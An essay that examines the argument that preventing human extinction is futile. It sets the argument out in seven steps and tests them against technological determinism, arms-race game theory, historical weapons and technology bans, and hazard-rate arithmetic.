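# Is It Futile to Try to Prevent Human Extinction? The Argument from War and Uncontrolled Technology

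## The argument and the terms it uses

The futility argument concludes from war and uncontrolled technology that trying to prevent human extinction is pointless. Its premises are that states compete to build more destructive weapons, wars keep breaking out, and no single government or company can halt either process. Someone who accepts these premises may infer that humanity will sooner or later destroy itself whatever policy it adopts, and that people who devote money or careers to preventing extinction are wasting them. Applied to artificial intelligence, the argument is that either humanity will be dead before machines become dangerous or nobody can control how the machines develop, so precautions achieve nothing.

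The worry behind the argument is about as old as nuclear weapons. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that humanity probably faced no significant risk of destruction before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from comets and asteroids. He counts the first atomic test as the first such risk that humans created, because some people feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but for Bostrom a risk exists whenever the best current estimate leaves some probability of disaster. The American and Soviet nuclear arsenals then created a much greater risk.

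### Extinction, existential risk and singularity

Extinction means the death of every human being. A war that left scattered survivors would not be extinction, even if it killed most of humanity.

Existential risk is a wider term than human extinction. Bostrom applies it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classes a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as endurable, because the damage would not be permanent and humanity could eventually recover. He is unsure about an all-out war between the United States and Russia, since the climatic effects are poorly known and a collapse of civilisation might leave survivors too weak to last. Human extinction could also happen without an existential catastrophe.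 If machines replaced humans and carried on thinking, intelligent life from Earth would survive.

A singularity here means a rapid rise to superintelligence (intelligence far greater than that of any human) in which each generation of intelligent machines builds a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that outdoes humans at every intellectual task will also outdo them at designing machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned this into an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The first premise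 is that there will be AI before long. The second is that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and the third is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

When Chalmers presented the argument in a talk, a critic on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that the phrase "absent defeaters" made the conclusion trivial, since it then said only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. The published paper defines the term more tightly. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters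 are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build such machines, or a decision to prevent anyone from building them. A ceiling on intelligence near the human level would also prevent a singularity, but it would make one of the premises false rather than count as a defeater.

So Chalmers's conclusion is conditional. He does not predict a singularity, and he says he cannot rule out a global war that ends technological progress first.

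### The seven steps

In its full form the futility argument runs as follows.

1. Ever more destructive technology keeps appearing, because no state, company or scientist can stop its development alone.
2. Wars recur, and the people who fight them use the means they have.
3. A danger that keeps recurring comes to pass eventually, so a world of recurring wars and growing destructive power ends in human extinction.
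4. No available policy changes that outcome.
5. An effort that cannot change the outcome is not worth making.
6. So trying to prevent human extinction is futile.
7. The same holds for trying to prevent harm from a singularity.

This is a composite. Its parts come from people who would mostly have rejected the whole.

Albert Einstein came close to the first two steps in 1945, when he wrote in *Control of Atomic Bomb* that wars are inevitable as long as there are sovereign nations with great power. He added that he was not predicting when war would come, "only that it is sure to come". (According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, the journalist Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the magazine version.) In a private letter that mentions his interview with Swing, Einstein wrote that clinging to the sovereignty of the major states makes the arms race inevitable, and that the arms race makes future wars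 inevitable. "The individual is simply powerless", he wrote. But he thought war was certain, not the death of everyone, and only while states kept their sovereignty. He denied step 4 by proposing a world government with a monopoly on military power as the remedy.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), a joint appeal by Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and other scientists, contains the best-known case for the second half of step 2. The signatories called it an illusion to hope that war might continue without modern weapons. They argued that both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, whatever they had agreed in peacetime. They concluded that humanity must abolish war itself, which again assumes that this is possible.

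Bostrom's discussion of nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) supplies a mechanism for step 1. In an unstable arms race, every competitor does best by adding to its arms, whatever its rivals do, so the race escalates even if nobody wants it. Foreseeing such a race may not prevent it. Bostrom notes that the one between the United States and the Soviet Union "was predicted but occurred nevertheless". The futility argument needs only competitors who cannot trust one another to stop. It does not need the stronger version of step 1 that scholars call technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

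Step 4 goes beyond what these authors claim, and it does not follow from the first three steps. Even if no one can stop a technology alone, several governments might be able to stop it together. People might also be able to change present trends, even if those trends would lead to extinction if they continued.

### Two ways to reach step 7

Step 7 extends the argument to the singularity, and a person can get there by two different roads.

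On one of them, war or some new weapon kills everyone before machines reach superintelligence. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), attributes a suggestion of this kind to the philosopher Jesse Prinz. In Chalmers's terms, extinction is then a situational defeater, and anyone who worked to make superintelligence safe was preparing for something that never came. This road requires humanity to destroy itself before the singularity, not just eventually, but steps 1 to 3 contain no dates.

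In the other version of the argument, AI is itself one of the technologies that nobody controls, so it will arrive whatever anyone does, even without a war. Chalmers met this view when he discussed his argument with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They wondered whether the American government might try to prevent human-level or greater AI because of the dangers, and the consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. If that reasoning holds for every government and company, no motivational defeater will ever succeed. Chalmers, however, thinks that if anything defeats a singularity, the cause will most likely be motivational.

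However, a singularity that nobody can stop may still go well or badly. Chalmers asks how people should design AI to get the best result if a singularity is inevitable, and the question makes sense only if designers have some influence over what they build. An argument from an inevitable singularity to futility must therefore also claim that competition removes this influence. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously because financial, intellectual and military rivalry may lead developers to ignore constraints that would make the machines safer.

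One argument for step 7 rests on the forecast that the singularity will never happen, and the other on the forecast that nothing can prevent it. These forecasts are incompatible, but a defender of step 7 can still use both arguments by claiming that one of the forecasts must come true and that effort is wasted either way. This defence works only if both arguments succeed.

### Pessimism, fatalism, futility and priority

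People who sound as though they are defending the futility argument are often defending something weaker, or something else.

Pessimism is the view that extinction is likely, for example that humanity will probably not survive the next few centuries. This view doesn't imply anything about whether to act, and the likelihood of extinction may even be the best reason to try to prevent it.

Fatalism is the view that extinction will come whatever anyone does. The Australian microbiologist Frank Fenner, who helped to eradicate smallpox, expressed this view clearly at the age of 95. "Whatever we do now is too late", he told the journalist Cheryl Jones (2010) in *Frank Fenner sees no hope for humans*. The Phys.org report *Humans will be extinct in 100 years says eminent scientist* (2010) lists his reasons as overpopulation, unbridled consumption and above all climate change, with wars over food among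 the consequences. Fenner therefore held something like step 4, but his reasons did not include the arms race.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, the word commonly refers to an attitude of resignation towards events that seem inevitable, but philosophers usually use it for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. Edward Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, records another sense, in which human choice and action have no influence on future events, and comments that on the face of it this is barely coherent. The fatalism in the futility argument is a local version of the sense Craig records, limited to a single event, human extinction. On this argument, governments can choose between disarming and rearming, and their choices affect many things, but every choice ends in extinction.

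Futility is a claim about what to do, namely that there is no point in trying to prevent extinction. Fatalism is the usual ground for it, but a person can hold either view without the other. Fenner tried not to voice his view, because other people were trying to do something. One can also arrive at futility, or near it, without fatalism, by arguing that prevention does change the odds but is worth little while so many other dangers remain. The philosopher David Thorstad has modelled this possibility. And someone can grant that things look bad but still think prevention is worth trying. Fenner's colleague Stephen Boyden told the press that "while there's a glimmer of hope, it's worth working to solve the problem". His argument depends on there being some hope, which a convinced fatalist would deny.

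The priority claim is that some other danger deserves the effort more. The researcher John Halstead makes a typical one in a passage that appears in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article (2022). He calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world, but judges engineered viruses, advanced AI and nuclear war "more pressing on the margin because they are so neglected". Someone who makes this kind of claim cannot also think that all prevention is futile, since the point is to move effort to where it does more good. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a priority claim against the singularity when he objected that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was the more important subject. Chalmers replied that a topic does not become unimportant because another is more important.

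### What would refute each step

The steps are open to different kinds of attack, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave its neighbours untouched.

Step 1 is a claim about history. The evidence against it would be a destructive technology that states wanted and could build but gave up for good. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, a retrospective written seventy years after the appeal, points to treaties that have constrained biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also describes nations still putting money and talent into more weapons and new types of them. Both observations can be true, so the wording of step 1 matters. One abandoned weapon is enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever stop anything, but not the claim that destructive power as a whole keeps growing.

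Step 2 combines two claims, that war recurs and that fighters use what they have. A decline in major wars that had lasted too long for luck to explain would be evidence against the first. Evidence against the second would be wars in which one side kept its worst weapons unused and accepted stalemate or defeat.

Step 3 is partly mathematical. Its critics must show that the hazard rate (the probability that the disaster happens in a given year or century, if it has not happened before) could fall fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of never meeting the disaster. Otherwise they must accept that a terrible war will come and give evidence from climate science, agriculture or demography that some people would survive it.

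Step 4 is a claim about every policy, so a single policy that made extinction less likely would refute it. Such a policy is hard to identify because nobody can observe the probability of extinction, and if a war does not break out, the policy may not be the reason. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, namely decisions that ended a crisis or agreements that removed weapons that would otherwise have been ready for use.

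Step 5 is a principle about value, so no historical record bears on it. A counterexample would refute it, such as a case in which postponing an inevitable loss is plainly worth the effort.

Step 6 follows from steps 4 and 5 provided that "the outcome" means the same thing in both. In step 4 it means that humanity eventually dies out. Step 5 is most plausible when "the outcome" covers everything anyone might care about, including how long people survive and how they live in the meantime. A critic who shows that the meaning shifts between the two steps can reject the inference to step 6 without refuting either of them.

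Evidence about timing would count against the first road in step 7, especially evidence that superintelligence is likely to arrive before any war or weapon that could kill everyone. Evidence against the second road would be cases where governments or developers slowed their work on AI, or changed what they built, because of AI's dangers, and their competitors did not take over the work they left undone.

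## Is technological development beyond anyone's control?

Several writers from the 1950s to the 1970s defended something close to step 1, the claim that nobody acting alone can stop ever more destructive technology from appearing, and some of their reasons are good. But they also thought people could do more than the futility argument allows.

### The case for step 1

The most concrete version of the argument comes from *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) by the mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argues that from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, new technology kept enlarging the scale of industry, trade and war, and societies absorbed the strain by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. By 1955 they were running out of room on Earth. Nuclear weapons, and the climate control that von Neumann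 expected within a few decades, could affect any part of the globe from any other, but each government still ruled only its own territory.

Von Neumann called a ban on the most dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to keep apart for long, and that even military secrecy can separate one field of research from the rest for only perhaps five years. Countries would also be tempted to cheat, because they could turn permitted civilian work to military use. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement, and von Neumann thought an authority capable of this could exist only after states had settled their conflicts. He added that industrial society values invention too much to accept such a restraint before the disaster has happened.

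He still thought survival possible, through "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". But he also wrote of climate control and similar powers that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". That forecast has a mixed record. The United States seeded clouds over South-East Asia from 1967 to 1972 to flood enemy supply routes, and in 1977 governments opened a treaty against hostile uses of weather and climate modification. Von Neumann also thought people could melt polar ice by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over it, for about the cost of building the railways, but no state has done so on any large scale.

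The French scholar Jacques Ellul (1954) makes a more general argument in *The Technological Society*. He uses "technique" to mean any set of standardised methods for reaching a given result, which includes office management and propaganda as well as machines. His two laws are that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible, and that it tends to grow geometrically because each new technique can combine with all the existing ones. On this account, individual inventors hardly matter, since anyone with up-to-date training can find the next step. Ellul claims that a society which encourages atomic research has to pass through the stage of the atomic bomb, because a bomb is the simplest use of atomic energy.

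That last claim fails for individual countries. Canada, Germany and Japan all built nuclear power stations without building a bomb, although they drew on knowledge from the American bomb project. Ellul also limits his first law to techniques taken as a whole and grants that any particular technique may run into barriers. This matters for the futility argument because people who want to prevent extinction need to stop, or survive, only the few technologies that could kill everyone.

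Ellul also rejected the charge of fatalism. In a 1964 foreword, he wrote that he was describing a probable development, and that a general war, an act of God or a large number of people determined to assert their freedom could prove him wrong. He thought the pressures he described would become inevitable only if people gave up their responsibilities.

The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), explains how people can lose control of technology even though machines have no will of their own. One way is technological drift, in which many separate innovations add up to consequences that nobody intended. Another is the technological imperative, in which a society that adopts a complicated system must also supply the fuel, parts, trained staff and rules it needs, and gradually rearranges itself to do so. Drift is a better basis for step 1 than Ellul's laws, because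 it requires only that each innovator look no further than the next innovation. But people who notice a drift can try to correct it.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argues that production technology develops in a fixed order, so that no society could reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. As evidence, he says that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology does not advance in sudden leaps, and that technical progress seems to him broadly predictable, though he admits that some past forecasts were ludicrous. The writer Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* gives many examples of simultaneous invention, including five inventors of the electric telegraph and four of photography. Heilbroner attributes the fixed order to limits on what a society knows and can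 make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a steam engine industry had to wait until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

However, a fixed order does not make the next stage inevitable. Even if nuclear power can come only after electricity, a society with electricity may not build nuclear power. Heilbroner himself says that the direction of technical advance depends partly on what a society rewards. For example, manufacture with interchangeable parts did not become established in France and England for lack of government interest or a market, but it succeeded in America largely because the government supported it. Simultaneous invention is better evidence for step 1, since it suggests that a single inventor's refusal would barely delay an invention. But it is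 much weaker evidence of what would happen if every major government refused.

Heilbroner settled for "soft determinism", a term he took from William James. He thought technology seemed to run by itself mainly in one period of history, when technical change had accelerated and the institutions that might guide it were still rudimentary. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of essays on the same question, Smith (1994) credits Heilbroner's article with renewing the debate among historians of technology.

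In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) makes a more general claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He argues that neglected lines of research get easier as instruments and knowledge improve elsewhere, until even a tiny effort succeeds or someone reaches the same capability by another route.

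The conjecture applies only if research continues, so it implies nothing about which capabilities humanity will obtain if research halts worldwide or civilisation collapses. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false even if research continues, because some possible technology might be too difficult for any amount of effort, or because people might never develop one that they could have developed. A permanent ban on a single weapon would be an example of the second case if it also blocked every other route to the same capability.

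Even if the conjecture is true, it does not predict when technologies will arrive, and Bostrom stresses that having a capability does not imply using it. He adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions around them. For example, the world is much safer if people learn to design new plagues after they can make a vaccine within days, rather than before. The completion conjecture therefore supports the claim that destructive capabilities will keep growing as long as research continues, but it gives no reason to think that this growth must end in extinction.

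### How states can race when neither wants to

A simple model from game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) shows how governments can continue developing a technology even when they see the danger. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

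| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by building. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Mutual building is the only equilibrium, which in game theory means an outcome where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Neither government has to be stupid or aggressive for this to happen, because although both can see the better outcome, neither can reach it alone.

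Now suppose other countries impose a penalty of 2 on a state that builds while its rival holds back. The lone builder's payoff falls from 4 to 2.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by building, so A does better to restrain. If B builds, A still does better to build. Mutual restraint is therefore now an equilibrium, and mutual building still is. Any penalty greater than 1 would have had the same effect.

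The penalty makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because each state still has to trust the other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A on average, while building is worth 2 whatever B does. A should therefore restrain itself only if *p* is more than one half.

The condition is stricter if a side can build in secret. If inspectors catch a lone builder only with probability *q*, the average penalty falls from 2 to 2*q*, and restraint pays only if 2*pq* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of cheats, A must be more than 83 per cent confident that B will show restraint. If they catch half or fewer, restraint does not pay even when A is certain that B will show it.

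A defender of step 1 will ask who imposes the penalty, which raises von Neumann's worry about a world authority again. Trading partners can impose it, or the rival itself can if the two states face the same choice every year. Suppose there is no outside penalty, and each state restrains itself until the other builds, then builds every year after that. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If a state values each year more than half as much as the one before, it does better to restrain itself. This too works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

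The numbers are invented, and real governments neither know their payoffs exactly nor agree about them. But in both tables, a state that holds back while its rival builds gets the worst result, so neither state can safely stop the race alone. In the second table, the two states can still stop it together. Step 1 can therefore be true while step 4 is false.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) seems at first to offer the best support for the futility argument in the philosophical literature. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are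 hard to produce, but nobody knew in advance that this would be the case. If anyone could have made nuclear weapons at home from common materials, civilisation might not have lasted long after the discovery.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would choose destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of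 the world's economic output for over a decade. Many people could survive that, so the hypothesis does not imply extinction.

Bostrom's prediction applies to a world that keeps inventing without changing how it governs itself, so the natural conclusion is that it should change how it governs itself. To argue that prevention is futile, one would also have to show that governments cannot bring about this change, and Bostrom spends much of the paper on how they might. He thinks a general halt to technological development would be neither practical nor desirable. Delaying particular dangerous technologies may help, but he expects that full protection would require far better policing and stronger global governance. At the extreme, he imagines everyone wearing a device that records them continuously. Many readers recoil at this with good reason, since a government with that power could become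 a permanent tyranny, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. The dangers and other drawbacks of a remedy may be grounds for objecting to it, but they don't prove that no remedy could work.

A vulnerability can also be temporary. In Bostrom's example, the danger from easy nukes ends when a later technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage from the explosions. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could do the same for engineered diseases. Such defences might not arrive in time, however. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but that could be because the urn contains none or because they just haven't reached one yet, so history offers little guidance. Bostrom doesn't say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

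### Is growth in destructive power a law?

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea of laws of historical development in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A scientific law holds wherever its conditions are met and rules certain events out, while a trend is a fact about a particular period and lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Population growth, for example, may continue for centuries and then change within a decade. Popper thought that people who believe in historical destiny mistake trends for laws because they cannot imagine a change in the conditions. Ellul seems to make this mistake when he claims that technical progress is irreversible. He bases the claim on "the whole of history", but a trend that has held throughout history may still end.

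Popper also argued that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow. This counts against Heilbroner's confidence in prediction. Even von Neumann, one of the best-informed scientists of his time, thought in 1955 that energy might be free within a few decades.

The determinist has a good answer to the distinction between trends and laws: state the conditions under which the trend continues. Destructive technology will keep growing as long as rival states exist, research continues, and nobody can punish a state that arms in secret. Popper did not object to conditional claims of this sort. But listing the conditions invites people to try to change them, and step 4 requires that nobody could succeed.

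American long-range missiles missed their targets by more than a kilometre in the early 1960s and by about a hundred metres in the 1980s. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that this improvement, which could seem like a natural trend, happened because particular people and organisations worked for it. Engineers who specialised in guidance promoted ever greater precision, and the Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missile silos. The Navy's first submarine missiles needed less accuracy because their targets were cities. Airlines, which used related navigation technology, cared more about cost and reliability once the instruments were accurate enough. The philosopher Daniel Little argues more generally, in a post on *technological inevitability* (2008), that technologies develop along contingent paths and that society shapes them as much as they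 shape society.

The determinist can reply that the missiles could destroy cities all along. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a more careful version of this reply in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). The details of a technology may depend on local politics while military and economic competition constrains the larger pattern, because societies that turn down powerful technologies tend to lose to those that adopt them. This is probably the best defence of step 1, and it protects the claim that destructive power grows, but it does not make accuracy a mere detail. A missile accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before launch gives both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. The engineers and officers in MacKenzie's history therefore influenced how dangerous the weapons were, even if they had little influence on whether such weapons existed.

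MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi later went further, arguing in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented is at least partly wrong. They interviewed American weapons designers and found that the work relies on judgement that no document fully records. Designers acquire it from experienced colleagues and from testing. Most later national programmes took longer than the original American one, even though their scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. If designers stopped working and retired without training successors, the skill would decay.

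The determinist will say that a committed state could acquire the skill again, and MacKenzie and Spinardi do not deny it. Loss of knowledge would then only cause a delay. But if a state needs several years to relearn how to build a weapon, its rivals have several years to notice, which raises the chance of detection that mattered so much in the arms-race example. The argument does not apply to every technology, since some dangerous knowledge may be easy to write down and copy.

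Other critics criticize the people who study extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, accuse the dominant school of existential-risk research of "an apparent commitment to technological determinism", among other faults of method. If they are right, researchers may overlook the option of not building a technology, and so may recommend policies that do more harm than good. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, had similarly argued that the field treats technology as humanity's destiny, meaning that it imagines possible futures mainly by asking what technology could make possible.

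Bostrom's texts only partly support this criticism. He says that one need not accept any strong form of determinism to see that technology sets many of the ground rules of human life, and his completion conjecture allows for capabilities that people obtain and never use. But he expects most important capabilities to arrive eventually if research continues, and someone who expects this will naturally spend more time on managing technologies than on refusing them. A determinist can fairly add that researchers may assume something without argument and still be correct. So neither Cremer and Kemp's charge nor the reply to it settles whether step 1 is true. To judge that, one has to look at what happened when people tried to stop a technology.

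### Technologies that people tried to stop

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace lists precedents for restraint in other fields, including medical research, nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Matthijs Maas, who works on law and technology policy, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than people assume. People underestimate it partly because technologies in daily use are easier to notice than abandoned ones.

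People abandon most ideas because they are not worth pursuing, so a long list of abandoned technologies is weak evidence by itself. A case tests step 1 only if someone badly wanted the technology and could have built it. Grace acknowledges this problem and allows, for example, that biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful. It also matters whether development stopped, was only delayed, or moved elsewhere.

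#### Biological weapons

The United States had a large biological weapons programme until 1969, when President Nixon ended it without waiting for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The American government has since said it believes Russia still has an offensive programme.

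The ban stopped the American programme and led the Soviet Union to hide its own. The difference is largely explained by how much each side wanted the weapons. American leaders already had nuclear weapons, and they doubted the military value of agents that act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. They had less to gain from building such weapons than is assumed in the arms-race table, and they gave up little by stopping. Soviet leaders wanted the weapons enough to break the treaty, and it gave them little reason to fear discovery.

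The determinist can fairly count the Soviet breach as support for step 1, since the model predicts a breach when detection is unlikely. The American response fits less well, because the United States did not restart its offensive programme even after it strongly suspected that the Soviets had one. One country's weapons programme therefore did not automatically lead its rival to build more weapons.

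#### Human cloning

In 1996, after 277 attempts, Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. Thirty years after Dolly's birth, no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned human. Technical difficulty explains some of this but probably not all, since Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys by a similar method.

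Work on cloning never stopped. Scientists continued to clone animals, and in 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. No cloned child has been born, but a determined group might still manage it, so it is safest to say only that this has been delayed. Few people seem to want it very much, since most infertile couples have other options and cloning babies has no military use.

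Grace points out that genetic technologies might make a country more competitive, yet countries have mostly held back from using them on people, without having explicitly agreed to hold back. A case from a neighbouring field supports her. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. His case shows that one scientist can break a widely shared norm, but a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A government that cared only about getting ahead of its rivals might have rewarded him. Any national advantage from editing embryos would take a generation to appear, so this is a weaker test of restraint than a weapon that could win a war next year.

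#### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Demand was much stronger for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Industry resisted for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It limited production, and later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

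This history contradicts one of von Neumann's reasons for despairing of bans. He thought worldwide enforcement would have to wait until states had resolved their conflicts, but the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the protocol during the Cold War, without needing a world government. Trade restrictions penalized states that refused to take part, and detection was good because the gases spread through the atmosphere, where scientists everywhere can measure them. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

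The protocol stopped almost all production for the banned uses, but demand moved to other chemicals. Customers could use other refrigerants, and some of the companies that made CFCs could also sell the replacements. Many of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the protocol in 2016 to reduce them as well. A determinist will object that refrigerants are unlike weapons because keeping CFCs doesn't help one state conquer another. This objection is sound, since the ozone treaty shows only that governments can stop a profitable technology and leaves open whether they can stop a decisive weapon.

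#### The case that is missing

That would require a technology that promised a decisive military advantage, that several states could build, that had no good substitute, and that all of them nevertheless gave up for good. None of the three histories meets all these conditions. Nuclear weapons come closer in military importance, but arms control has limited them without abolishing them. The lack of such a case gives step 1 some support, though less than it seems. If governments abandon a weapon early, nobody finds out how decisive it would have been, so the most impressive cases of restraint may be the hardest to recognise.

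Dafoe's argument from competition and the Soviet breach give reason to expect that states will seldom give up a weapon they badly want when they cannot tell whether their rivals are building it. Whether they can tell depends partly on inspections and monitoring, which governments can set up. Step 1 is credible in this limited form, but then policy can still affect the outcome.

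## Must recurring war end in extinction?

The futility argument relies on steps 2 and 3 to get from destructive weapons to extinction. These steps claim that wars recur, that the people who fight them use the weapons they have, and that a recurring danger eventually comes to pass. The last claim follows from arithmetic only in one special case.

### When "eventually" follows

If the hazard rate is a constant *p* per year, humanity survives one year with probability 1 − *p* and *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)ᵗ. For any *p* above zero, the second probability shrinks towards zero as the years pass, though more slowly when *p* is smaller. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving a millennium is about 1 in 23,000.

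Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985). He divided history into two states, "armed defense" (which includes limited wars) and "global war". Before nuclear weapons, the world could pass from either state to the other, as it did in 1914, 1918, 1939 and 1945. Hellman proposed treating global war in the nuclear age as an absorbing state, meaning one that the world could not leave. He compared deterrence to a game in which someone tosses a coin until it shows heads and then dies. He concluded that a third world war was "a mathematical certainty" on the world's current path, and he thought it made no difference "whether the probability varies with time".

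That last claim is false. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that.

| Century | Chance of surviving to its end if the hazard stays at 10% | Hazard if it halves each century | Chance of surviving to its end if the hazard halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 5% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 73% | 2.5% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 66% | 1.25% | 82.3% |
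| 5 | 59% | 0.625% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.02% | 81.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | almost 0 | 81.3% |

A constant hazard makes survival hopeless, but if the hazard halves each century, humanity has about an 81 per cent chance of never meeting the disaster, even though the danger never quite reaches zero. As a rough check, the chance of ever meeting the disaster cannot exceed the sum of the hazards in all centuries, and 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on comes to 20 per cent.

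However, the hazard has to fall fast enough. Suppose it is 1/10 in the first century, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *k* centuries is then 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 and so on, which cancels to 9/(9 + *k*). That is 8 per cent after a hundred centuries, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Extinction is certain if the sum of the hazards grows without limit, as it does here, but there is some chance of surviving indefinitely if the sum is finite and no single hazard is 100 per cent.

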